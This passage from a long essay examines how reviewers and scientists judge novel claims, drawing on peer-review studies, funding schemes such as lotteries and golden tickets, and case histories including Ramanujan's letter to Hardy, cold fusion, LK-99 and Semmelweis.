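The experimenters randomly assigned the evaluators but couldn't randomize how novel the proposals were. They controlled for the authors' records and the format of the proposals, which left 689 evaluations to analyze, but concede that very novel proposals may be worse on average. Nobody recorded which proposals would have worked, so the experiment doesn't measure how often evaluators wrongly rejected a proposal.

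### What became of rejected manuscripts

Another approach is to track how rejected papers do elsewhere. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 manuscripts, and editors rejected 722 without review. Other journals later published 757 of the 946 rejected manuscripts.

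On average, the editors and referees chose sensibly. Chengdu Institute of Biology's *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015) reports that manuscripts editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those sent to referees. Manuscripts that referees scored lower also received fewer. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review. Siler called this "shocking" in a news report that Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014) quotes.

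The journals' rejection of all 14 of the most-cited papers is less surprising given how few papers they accepted. They took 62 of the 819 manuscripts that eventually appeared somewhere, or 7.6 percent. A random draw of 62 would include, on average, one of the top 14, and would include none about a third of the time. The result is therefore poor evidence that editors avoid the best papers, but it does suggest that their skill at recognizing decent papers didn't extend to exceptional ones. Publishing in a famous journal probably attracts citations, so the result is somewhat more surprising than this calculation implies.

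*Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014) quotes the study's methods section, which limits the comparison to rejected manuscripts that were "eventually published". That leaves out 189 manuscripts, including any correct paper that every journal refused.

Larger comparisons are more favorable to the journals. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts later received about 40 percent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them. Both groups appeared in the same journals, so readership is unlikely to explain the gap. In *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011) followed 507 submissions to a single journal. Papers it published received 1.6 times the average number of citations for the group, compared with 1.1 times for papers that appeared elsewhere,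 though readership could explain some of this difference.

### A preference for novelty at 49 journals

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found that novel manuscripts were easier to publish than less novel ones, which suggests that reviewers don't generally dislike novelty. They analyzed 20,538 manuscripts sent to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 sent to 47 journals in the physical sciences.

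They looked for unusual pairs of journals in each manuscript's reference list. For every pair, they calculated

score = (times cited together − times expected by chance) / standard deviation of the number expected by chance

A low score for a pair of journals means that authors rarely cite them together. A manuscript's novelty depended on the 10th-percentile score among its pairs, which reflected the most unusual ones, and its conventionality depended on the median score. A manuscript could therefore be both novel and conventional if it mixed a few unusual pairs with many familiar ones.

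The journals accepted 32 percent of the manuscripts. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. It was 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional, although *Cell* was an exception. Novel work apparently had the best chance of acceptance when the rest of the paper was mostly conventional.

Much of the preference for novel work came from editors. Across the journals, referees' recommendations hardly varied with novelty, and referees did not disagree more about novel manuscripts. But when referees were equally enthusiastic, editors accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, the difference was 18 points.

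The study's weakness is that it couldn't trace many rejected manuscripts. The researchers calculated novelty from the reference lists of published versions, so they left out manuscripts that were never published. They were missing about half of *Cell*'s rejections and could use only 15 percent of the 44,350 submissions received by the physics journals' publisher. If the missing rejections were unusually novel, the real preference for novelty could be smaller than the study found, or absent. The researchers compared early and published versions of 2,778 *Cell* manuscripts and found that their novelty scores usually agreed, but they couldn't make this comparison for manuscripts that were never published.

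### Why the studies disagree

Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) studied published papers that cited pairs of journals nobody had cited together before. According to the summary in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (Zhuang and Acuna, 2019), these papers tended to appear in lower-tier journals and attracted fewer citations than other papers at first but more in the long run.

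Zhuang and Acuna studied 170,000 American research grants and the 920,000 publications that came from them. They scored each grant by how unusual its mix of topics was compared with earlier grants. Papers from a completely novel grant would on average receive about twice as many citations as papers from a completely conventional one. Novelty itself may lead to more citations, or panels may hold novel proposals to a higher standard, so that the ones they fund are unusually good. Either explanation would produce much the same data.

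| Study | What the judges had | What counted as novel | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Short proposals | Keyword pairs with no precedent | Lower scores for the most novel | How the ideas turned out |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Finished manuscripts | Rare pairs of cited journals | More acceptances | Many of the rejections |
| Wang, Veugelers and Stephan | Finished papers | New pairs of cited journals | Lower-tier journals, slow recognition | All unpublished work |
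| Zhuang and Acuna | Grant applications | Unusual mix of topics | More citations | All rejected applications |

The studies may conflict partly because they measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted combinations with no precedent, as did Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, and both groups found signs of a penalty. Teplitskiy and colleagues counted rare combinations, which other authors may have used before. A journal could easily welcome rare combinations and resist unprecedented ones. Even in the grant experiment, a little novelty raised scores. But the studies also differ in field and in how far the research had progressed, and none applied both measures to the same decisions.

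Teplitskiy and colleagues favor an explanation based on timing, from a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom. An idea can change reviewers' minds only if they doubt it at first. Finished papers have results that can overcome that doubt, which grant proposals lack. Unbiased reviewers who like surprising discoveries could therefore reject a novel proposal and later accept the paper that came out of it. This explains quite well why the results of the grant experiment differed from those of the 49 journals, but it doesn't explain why finished papers with unprecedented combinations ended up in lower-tier journals.

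If the timing explanation is right, authors whose work depends on a new framework are at a disadvantage, because their results can persuade only people who can follow them. A reviewer who can't follow a finished proof may find it no more convincing than a proposal.

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared areas of the life sciences that had lost a leading researcher to an early death with similar areas that hadn't. After the death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests that a dominant figure can keep newcomers out. It doesn't show that referees were rejecting them, because outsiders may have chosen not to compete with a famous scientist.

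### What citations and keywords miss

Most of these researchers used citations to measure how good a paper was, but citations measure influence, and a wrong paper can be influential. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected more than 3,000 letters in prominent journals that criticized particular papers. They found no evidence that a critical letter changed how often other researchers later cited the paper. The letters received only a small fraction of the citations that the papers they criticized did.

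The 14 highly cited papers in Siler's study may have been wrong, and the journals may have been right to reject them. An uncited paper may also be correct. Mathematicians ignored Kurt Heegner's proof for years, and a citation count during that time would have made its rejection look like good judgment.

Measures of novelty can also miss ideas that don't fit existing categories. The grant experiment used a standard medical vocabulary of 26,579 terms, all for things medicine already recognized, so its measure could detect an unusual combination of known subjects but not a concept that had no name yet. Heegner's proof relied on an old book about a branch of number theory, so a program that looked for odd combinations of references might have classified it as conventional.

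Work that changes a framework is also too rare to affect an average. Suppose one manuscript in 10,000 is right and depends on concepts reviewers lack. The 27,323 manuscripts that Teplitskiy and colleagues analyzed would include about three, and the journals could have rejected all three and still shown a clear preference for novelty. The studies are good evidence of how reviewers treat unfamiliar mixtures of familiar ideas. For stranger work, we mostly have case histories, including the lists of rejected Nobel work, and these leave out the unconventional work that failed.

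### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Reviewers' scores often don't settle whether to accept a paper. At the machine-learning conference ICLR, an "area chair" then makes the judgment call. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 borderline submissions from 2019 to 2025. Among papers with the same scores, the acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for those with no author from a top-25 institution.

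The conference hides authors' names from reviewers and area chairs, but authors may post a preprint before the decision, which reveals who they are. The gap was 3.4 points for papers with such a preprint and 0.2 points for the rest. Area chairs who weren't sure about a paper seem to have been influenced by where it came from.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether this was unfair by tracking how the papers did afterward. If area chairs had held authors from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard, those authors' accepted papers should have done better than other accepted papers, and their rejected papers better than other rejected papers. The researchers ran 27 such tests, covering institution, country and gender, and measured success by citations, novelty and other criteria. After they corrected for the number of tests, none showed that area chairs had held a disadvantaged group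 to a higher standard.

As the researchers point out, this doesn't rule out that the area chairs relied on prestige. If prestige predicts quality on average, relying on it would produce the same results. Double-blind review is meant to prevent this use of base rates, which may work well for ordinary papers but still fail for the rare outsider with an important result, because the average is a poor guide to that person's work.

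How authors describe their work may also matter. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* and their public reviews, using a language model to find sentences in which authors promoted their own contributions. Both authors and reviewers emphasized new results more than new theories or methods, though reviewers considered a wider range of contributions. Stronger promotion was associated with more favorable reviews for highly novel papers, and with more disagreement among reviewers about novelty for moderately novel ones.

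All of these papers had been accepted, so they can't show how often reviewers missed a paper's point and rejected it. But the emphasis on results suggests that an author with a new theory should lead with something the theory lets people find out.

### Lotteries, reserved funds and golden tickets

Several funders have tried to support good ideas that panels reject. Funding a wrong idea only wastes a grant, so funders can tolerate many such mistakes, but each one uses up money that could have gone to a right idea.

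In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weakest proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest, or among those near the cutoff. New Zealand's Health Research Council runs one of its grant schemes this way. Supporters argue that rankings near the cutoff are mostly noise. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis which estimated that 59 percent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them, and that only 9 percent of all applications would have won funding every time.

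Suppose a funder has 20 grants for 100 borderline proposals, two of which contain a right idea that breaks with the field. A lottery would fund 0.4 of the two on average. If reviewers would have rejected both for being strange, the lottery does better. But if reviewers would have picked the right ideas twice as often as a lottery would, they would have funded about 0.8, and the lottery halves this. In every case, at least 18 of the 20 grants go to other proposals, so the lottery hardly changes the number of false acceptances. It reduces false rejections only when reviewers judge unconventional work worse than chance, and it can't help a proposal that reviewers removed before the draw.

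Funders can also reserve money for risky proposals. This deliberately lowers the bar, so it should reduce false rejections and increase false acceptances. But the same kind of reviewer usually decides who gets the money. Zhuang and Acuna describe a study of European programs meant to encourage risky research, which found that reviewers penalized applicants for taking risks. In their own data, the three programs with the largest shares of highly novel grants were all ordinary programs, and EAGER, the American program for early exploratory ideas, was not among them.

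Lowering the bar for everyone may waste less money than expected. Wang describes an American health institute that used extra stimulus money to fund 165 grants its ranking would have rejected. Per dollar, they had about as much citation impact as 458 grants that met the cutoff, though the comparison wasn't precise enough to show that the two groups were equally good. Wang also notes that the clearest evidence of a funding rule producing more exceptional work comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over many years. That scheme changed what happened to scientists after the award, not how reviewers scored proposals.

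The third remedy, the "golden ticket", lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each of its reviewers one golden ticket per round since 2017. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request. The idea is appealing for work that needs an unfamiliar framework, because only one reviewer has to understand it.

Imagine a panel of four, in which each reviewer independently has a 10 percent chance of understanding a right claim and a 5 percent chance of falling for a wrong one:

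| Rule | Right claims that pass | Wrong claims that pass | Wrong claims passed for each right one, if 1 in 1,000 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of four must approve | 0.4% | 0.05% | 130 |
| One approval is enough | 34% | 19% | 540 |

Letting one reviewer decide rescues about a third of the right claims, which would otherwise have almost no chance. It also lets through nearly a fifth of the wrong ones. The second figure is plausible, since in a set of Swiss grant applications that Wang cites, 22 percent of the unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. Giving each reviewer only one ticket limits the number of wasted grants, but a right claim must then compete for the ticket with whatever else that reviewer likes.

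Wang tested whether a lone supporter's enthusiasm predicts success, using 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected. He measured the gap between each paper's highest and second-highest scores, adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. He then compared the later citations of papers that different selection rules would have rescued, with each rule limited to 10 percent of the number of papers accepted that year. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers chosen at random, while those with the highest average scores did 7.75 percentile points better. In a separate comparison of 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, having one reviewer above the acceptance threshold made almost no difference.

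For ordinary research, then, a funder with some extra money would do better to fund the next proposals in the existing ranking. The case for golden tickets depends on rare, exceptional work, and Wang acknowledges that an average over thousands of papers can't rule out a benefit for such work. He also could not find a citation record for about 30 percent of the rejected papers. And a reviewer who can rescue only one proposal may choose it with more care than one who is giving a high score. Villum Fonden's records could show whether reviewers do this, but the published study of its program used interviews and surveys about how grantees saw risk rather than data on how the projects turned out.

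## Testing consequences without accepting the theory

A judge who can't follow a new theory may still be able to check one of its consequences. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars close to the eclipsed Sun to see how far its gravity bent their light. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied a shift of 1.75 seconds of arc at the Sun's edge, twice what physicists could get from Newton's theory. A skilled astronomer could measure the photographs without understanding curved space.

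A consequence test is a check like this one, made with concepts the judge already has. The shift of the stars was a new prediction. A judge can also check whether a theory recovers known results, as relativity does when it gives almost exactly Newton's answers for weak gravity. In mathematics, the judge can put numbers into a general formula and see whether both sides match. For other theories, the judge can look for practical effects, such as fewer deaths in a hospital.

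Recovering known results is usually the weakest evidence for a theory, because authors know the answers beforehand and can adjust the theory until it fits. Failing to recover them is much stronger evidence against it. The judge also has to know that the tested consequence follows from the theory. If only the author can derive it, a failed test still counts against the author's claim, but a successful one may have little to do with the theory.

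### What Hardy could check in Ramanujan's letter

In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a 25-year-old clerk in Madras who had failed his college examinations, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. According to Wolfram's *Who Was Ramanujan?* (2016), the letter came with at least eleven pages of results, most of them formulas without proofs.

In *Ramanujan*, Hardy (1940) chose fifteen formulas from the letters and described how a professional would react to them. One was a classical result of Laplace's, and another had appeared in a 1907 paper by the English mathematician L. J. Rogers. Hardy had proved results similar to a third. He was an expert on integrals and managed to prove two formulas of that kind, but with much more trouble than he had expected. Some formulas for infinite series were harder than they looked, and three others baffled him completely.

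Those three involved continued fractions, in which the denominator of a fraction contains another fraction, whose denominator contains another, and so on forever. Berndt and Rebák (2025), in *The Rogers–Ramanujan Continued Fraction*, give one of them in this form:

e^(−2π/5) / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = √((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2

Anyone with a calculator can check it. On the left, e^(−2π/5) is 0.2846095 and e^(−2π) is 0.0018674. Without the deeper layers, the left side is 0.2846095 ÷ 1.0018674, or 0.2840790. The right side is 1.9021130 − 1.6180340, which is also 0.2840790. The next layer of the fraction changes only the ninth decimal place.

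This agreement is strong evidence but not a proof. The right side contains six whole numbers. Someone who tried every value from 1 to 10 in all six places would have a million expressions, and perhaps a few percent chance that one matched to seven decimals by luck. Ten more matching decimals would make such a coincidence practically impossible. The formula is a special case of a general relation that Ramanujan sent to Hardy. A reader in 1913 could have tested the special case sixteen years before anyone published a proof of the general relation, in 1929.

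The correct versions of known formulas in Ramanujan's letter made it less likely that he was a crank, but a person copying from books would have got them right too. Correct formulas that an expert had never seen were evidence against copying.

The table below covers 10,000 imaginary letters from unknown authors. Cranks pass each check 1 percent of the time, and outstanding mathematicians pass 90 percent of the time. Copyists always pass the first check, but only one in 1,000 passes the second, and one in ten of those passes the third.

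| Kind of author | Letters at the start | Known formulas are correct | Hardy proves some new ones | An unexplained one passes a numerical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crank | 9,900 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Copyist | 99 | 99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Outstanding mathematician | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Probability of an outstanding mathematician | 0.01% | 0.5% | 43% | 97% |

Hardy's actual reasoning was less formal but similar. The novelist C. P. Snow, in a passage reproduced by IMSc, a mathematics institute in Chennai, says that Hardy first took Ramanujan for a fraud, then discussed the letter that evening with his collaborator, John Littlewood. Hardy decided that the three formulas he couldn't prove must be true, because "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also thought great mathematicians were more common than frauds with that much skill. Hardy wrote down this reasoning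 long after Ramanujan had become famous, and admitted that he could not be impartial about him.

Hardy replied on February 8. MacTutor's *8th February* quotes him dividing the results into those already known or easy to deduce, those that were new but mainly curious, and those that seemed new and important. He asked for proofs, and in late March he was still asking for one about the continued fractions. But he had begun asking how to bring Ramanujan to Cambridge before he sent his first reply. His checks had convinced him that Ramanujan was worth supporting, though not that every formula was right.

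### The mathematicians who did not respond

Ramanujan had already written to two other English mathematicians, whom Littlewood later named as H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson. Wolfram says neither responded, while Snow, quoted in IMSc's *Baker & Hobson*, says both returned the papers without comment. No record of either man's reasons survives, so we can only guess at them.

The most plausible guess is that Baker and Hobson could test less of the work than Hardy could. Baker worked on algebraic geometry and Hobson on mathematical analysis, fields that Wolfram considers fairly far from what Ramanujan was doing. In his letter to Hardy, Ramanujan discussed a statement from one of Hardy's books and included integrals like those Hardy had studied.

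If the earlier letters resembled Hardy's, their best evidence was also in the middle. Hardy's letter opened by presenting a fairly well-known technique as if it were new, followed by vague claims about prime numbers. The last surviving page contains this:

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12

The equation 1 + 2 + 3 + … = −1/12 is false in the ordinary sense, since the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on grow without limit. Ramanujan meant something else. The sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … has a finite value when s is greater than 1, and a standard method extends the resulting function to other values of s. When s is −1, the terms become 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the extended function equals −1/12.

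M. J. M. Hill, a London professor, saw some of Ramanujan's statements about such series and concluded that he had "got on to wrong lines". Ramanujan told Hardy that anyone who heard this result would direct him to the lunatic asylum. A consequence test can reject a correct result if the judge and the author mean different things by the same symbols.

### The claims about prime numbers

According to Wolfram, Hardy immediately classed only the results about counting primes as new and important. Those results were wrong. Ramanujan had said that his formula for the number of primes below a given value would usually be exact up to 100 million, and otherwise off by 1 or 2. Hardy later compared the formula with a count of the primes below 10 million. There are 664,579, and the formula was off by 88.

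That is an error of about one part in 7,500, so a judge looking for rough agreement would have been impressed. The checks Ramanujan quoted stopped at 1,000, where the formula was off by about 0.2. Littlewood traced the mistake to a false assumption about the zeta function, the same function that gives −1/12.

Of the fifteen formulas Hardy chose, one is false and another is misleading, though neither concerns the count of primes. The formulas Hardy could confirm were good evidence that Ramanujan was an extraordinary mathematician, but weaker evidence for any particular claim Hardy hadn't checked, especially in an area where Ramanujan lacked the standard methods.

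Even very many successful checks may not be enough to establish a claim. An older formula for the number of primes below a given value, which Gauss studied, slightly overestimates the count at every value for which Hardy had data, up to a billion. Gauss and others thought it probably always would. Littlewood proved that it underestimates the count at infinitely many values, although nobody had found one.

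### Cold fusion, fast neutrinos and LK-99

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Their apparatus at the University of Utah passed a current through a palladium electrode in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physics Today reported that they claimed more than 10 watts of excess heat per cubic centimeter of palladium for over 120 hours.

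Physicists could test the claim without a theory of what palladium was doing. Ordinary deuterium fusion mostly happens in two ways, and about half the reactions release a neutron. *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) gives the energy released as 3.27 million electronvolts for one and 4.03 million for the other. Producing ten watts would require about 17 trillion reactions a second, which would release about 8 trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone nearby within minutes. Fleischmann and Pons had measured far fewer neutrons and were in good health.

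By early May, a panel of physicists had rejected the Utah claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Cold Fusion Dispute Boils; Panelists Ridicule Claims* notes that they reserved judgment on a much smaller effect reported by Steven Jones of Brigham Young University. A government panel advised against special funding in a July draft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*. By the time the panel finished its report in November, other laboratories had tried to reproduce the heat and got unpredictable results. Scientific American reports that a second government review, in 2004, again found the evidence inconclusive.

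Later a Google-funded team tried again, in case the field had given up too soon. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reported no evidence of the effect. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, Ball considers the team right about its more modest hope that hydrogen inside palladium would be worth studying. In 2025 the team reported that, when it fired deuterium ions at palladium, packing extra deuterium into the metal raised the fusion rate by about 15 percent. The device used vastly more energy than the fusion released, so the result doesn't support the 1989 claim.

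In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had traveled faster than light. They had covered the 730 kilometers from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Physicists could compare this with evidence from 1987, when neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away reached Earth a few hours before its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they should have arrived about four years before it. The comparison wasn't decisive, because the star's neutrinos had roughly a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, and speed might depend on energy.

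The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow then calculated that neutrinos moving so fast should lose much of their energy on the way. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, found no such loss. OPERA repeated its measurement in November with shorter pulses and again found that the neutrinos arrived early, but the new run used the same timing equipment. In February 2012 the collaboration disclosed a badly connected fiber-optic cable that could explain the result. ICARUS timed seven neutrinos the following month and found that they traveled at the speed of light, within the margin of error. By June, nine months after the announcement, OPERA's corrected result agreed with that of ICARUS.

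In July 2023 a South Korean team reported that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. Superconductors have no electrical resistance and expel magnetic fields, and laboratories can measure both without knowing why a material superconducts. The ingredients were cheap, so other groups made samples and tested the claim in less than four weeks. According to an early theoretical calculation, LK-99 had features that could favor superconductivity, but so do many materials that aren't superconductors.

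By mid-August, experimenters had explained the main observations. The sharp drop in resistance came from copper sulfide, an impurity that changes structure at about the same temperature. Ordinary magnetism could explain why some samples partly floated above a magnet. A group at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew crystals without the impurity and found that they were insulators.

### Why refuting usually takes less than confirming

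If a theory implies something false, the theory is false, at least as stated. A true implication doesn't prove it, though, because a rival theory may imply the same thing. Velikovsky, who thought Venus had begun as a comet, predicted that it would be hot, and its surface turned out to be hot enough to melt lead. In 1962 the physicist Valentine Bargmann and the astronomer Lloyd Motz wrote to *Science* to credit him with this prediction and another about radio noise from Jupiter. But Venus's thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat whatever the planet's origin. Velikovsky had also expected petroleum gases around Venus, but spacecraft found clouds of sulfuric acid.

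Passing a test supports a theory only to the extent that a wrong theory would probably have failed it. Suppose a claim has a 1 percent chance of being right, and right claims pass a test 95 percent of the time. If 20 percent of wrong claims also pass, passing raises the probability that the claim is right to only about 4.6 percent, and failing lowers it to about 0.06 percent. If only one wrong claim in 1,000 would pass, passing raises the probability to 91 percent.

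Critics can also choose what to test. OPERA would have had to rule out every important fault in its equipment to establish its result, but ICARUS cast serious doubt on that result by accurately timing only seven neutrinos.

A claim is harder to refute when it doesn't specify the conditions under which the effect should appear. LK-99 came with a recipe and a temperature range, whereas supporters of cold fusion could always blame a failed experiment on the wrong kind of palladium or too little absorbed deuterium. No single experiment can refute a claim that an effect sometimes happens, so even the 2019 team wrote only that it had "yet" to find evidence.

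### Semmelweis's figures

Confirmation can also fail to persuade even when the practical effect is large. In the 1840s, Vienna's General Hospital had one maternity clinic that trained medical students and another that trained midwives. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the deaths in the students' clinic. From July 1840 through October 1846, 2,117 of 18,793 women died, or 11.3 percent, most of them from childbed fever.

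Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician there, had a colleague who died after being cut with a scalpel during an autopsy. Semmelweis saw that the colleague's body had the same internal damage as the mothers' bodies. He concluded that doctors were carrying particles from corpses on their hands, and in May 1847 he had the doctors start washing their hands in a chlorine solution. From June 1847 through February 1849, 122 of 6,189 women died, or 2.0 percent. In 1848 mortality was 1.3 percent in both clinics.

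Mortality had already fallen to 4.9 percent between November 1846 and March 1847, before the washing began, so washing cannot account for that drop. Semmelweis explained that another assistant had replaced him during those months, and that this assistant and his students rarely attended autopsies. Semmelweis, who performed them regularly, returned in late March, and mortality in April was 18.3 percent. He offered this explanation after the fact, but the rise on his return is hard to explain if corpses had nothing to do with the disease.

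The clinic had also sometimes sent sick women to other wards, where their deaths didn't count in its figures. Stang and colleagues calculated that these transfers could explain the improvement in 1848 only if about 360 more women had died elsewhere in the hospital, eight times the number who died in the clinic. They consider that unrealistic.

Doctors outside Vienna at first saw much weaker evidence. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, explain that an early report covered only the last seven months of 1847, when mortality was 3.0 percent. The rate for the first five months appeared to be 5.6 percent, probably because someone had written 912 births instead of 312 for February. The correct rate would be 7.8 percent. Johann Klein, Semmelweis's superior, attributed the difference to natural variation. He had some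 grounds for this, since monthly mortality in 1841 had ranged from under 1 percent to over 22 percent. Semmelweis published the better 1848 results only in 1861.

The Copenhagen professor Carl Levy also objected that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's nails could not kill a patient. This would be a good objection to an ordinary poison, but bacteria multiply. Semmelweis couldn't give this answer because he blamed decaying matter, and he later dismissed a suggestion that microscopic parasites caused some cases. Levy had found a real weakness in the proposed mechanism, as Jeffreys did with his calculation against Wegener's forces, but he did not explain why mortality had changed.

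Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, shows that doctors' reactions to Semmelweis were less uniform than the popular story suggests. Many agreed that chlorine washing prevented some cases of childbed fever but rejected his claim that every case had the same cause. Their doubt was reasonable, because the drop in deaths after washing could not show whether the chlorine was removing decaying matter or living germs. But doctors didn't have to settle that question before washing. Chlorine was cheap and the disease was often fatal, so even a 10 percent chance that washing worked was reason enough to try it.

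Lynøe and colleagues contrast this with the quick acceptance of Joseph Lister's antiseptic surgery, which rested on a far smaller study of 75 patients in 1870. Doctors were quicker to accept Lister's evidence because it fitted ideas they already held. By then Pasteur had proposed that microorganisms cause infections. Lister's spray also treated the air above the wound, which fitted the older belief that bad air spread disease and placed less blame on surgeons' hands.

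### When the consequences are out of reach

Semmelweis could see results within weeks. Continents move only a few centimeters a year, too slowly for anyone in the 1920s to measure directly, so Wegener's supporters had to rely on indirect evidence. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015, after decades of work and about a billion dollars. At that price, funders need good reasons to take a theory seriously before they pay to test it.

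Other tests are feasible but don't distinguish between the leading theories. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon. This refuted Ptolemy's ancient system, in which Venus could never appear nearly full. It did not show that Copernicus was right to put the Sun at the center, because the same phases would occur in Tycho Brahe's rival system, where the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled a stationary Earth.

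### When a failed test is not the theory's fault

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that nobody tests a theory by itself. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and what else might be affecting the result. A failed test shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where the planet should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. When Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted path, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. This time Newton's theory was at fault,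 and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy.

Le Verrier's two explanations looked equally reasonable when he proposed them. Both saved Newton's theory by adding an assumption, but each also gave astronomers something new to look for. It is fair to judge any such rescue of a theory by whether it gives people something new to check. In the fall of 1847, Semmelweis's results got worse after doctors examined a woman with an infected tumor and then other patients. He had assumed that only corpses carried the dangerous matter, but now he made doctors wash between patients as well. Mortality then fell to 1.3 percent in 1848.

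Some supporters of cold fusion answer the missing-neutrons objection by proposing a reaction that produces only helium and heat. This proposal can also be tested, because the amount of helium should match the heat. The test is difficult because air contains helium, so a small leak can contaminate the sample.

When an author blames a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption, judges who lack the framework can check whether the revised claim passes a new test, but they often can't tell whether the revision follows from the theory or the author has quietly abandoned part of it. To tell the difference, they need to learn enough of the theory to work out its consequences themselves.

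## Learning the new framework in order to judge it

Learning an unfamiliar theory can take months or years, and a judge has to decide whether to spend that time before knowing whether the theory is sound. Suppose a mathematician needs 12 months to learn a theory and would value learning a correct one as much as 100 months of ordinary work. By the earlier rule for investigations, the theory is worth studying only if it has more than a 12 percent chance of being right, and few unorthodox claims have a chance close to that.

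But a reader may pick up useful techniques even if the main claim fails. Let C be the time spent, B the benefit if the theory is right, and S the value of what the reader learns either way. Studying is worthwhile when pB + S is larger than C, which gives

p > (C − S) / B

If S is worth 10 months, the threshold drops from 12 percent to 2 percent. So a specialist who already wants the techniques can have good reason to study work that everyone else ignores.

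Each specialist has a reason to wait for someone else to learn the new framework, because one reader spends the time and the whole field finds out whether the theory is right. If 50 specialists would each gain 5 months from knowing, the answer is worth 250 months to the field but only 5 to whoever does the reading.

### How de Branges and Perelman found readers

In 1984 Louis de Branges of Purdue University claimed to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture, which dated from 1916. It concerns functions of the form

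f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

that are defined for complex numbers z of size less than 1 and never take the same value twice. Ludwig Bieberbach conjectured that the size of aₙ is never more than n. Mathematicians had proved this only as far as a₆.

Specialists had reasons to ignore de Branges. He had previously announced results that turned out to be wrong. His proof came at the end of a book manuscript of nearly 400 pages, and it used a theory he had largely developed himself. But the argument came down to an inequality that people could check without learning the theory. His colleague Walter Gautschi tested many cases on a computer and then phoned Richard Askey, an expert on such inequalities. Askey recognized the inequality as one he and George Gasper had proved in 1976.

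That spring de Branges visited Leningrad, where a seminar of specialists went through the proof with him. One of them, Isaak Milin, had proposed a conjecture that implies Bieberbach's, and de Branges's argument proved both. So the seminar had the right background and a direct interest in the answer. Its members confirmed the proof within months and helped him replace much of his own machinery with standard methods. The version he published in 1985 was 16 pages long.

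De Branges later posted several claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists did not accept.

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture took longer to check, mainly because he wrote so tersely. He posted three papers, about 70 pages, between November 2002 and July 2003. They completed a program that Richard Hamilton had started two decades earlier. Hamilton's method, Ricci flow, gradually evens out the curvature of a shape, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. But parts of the shape could collapse or pinch off in ways Hamilton could not control, and Perelman showed how to control them.

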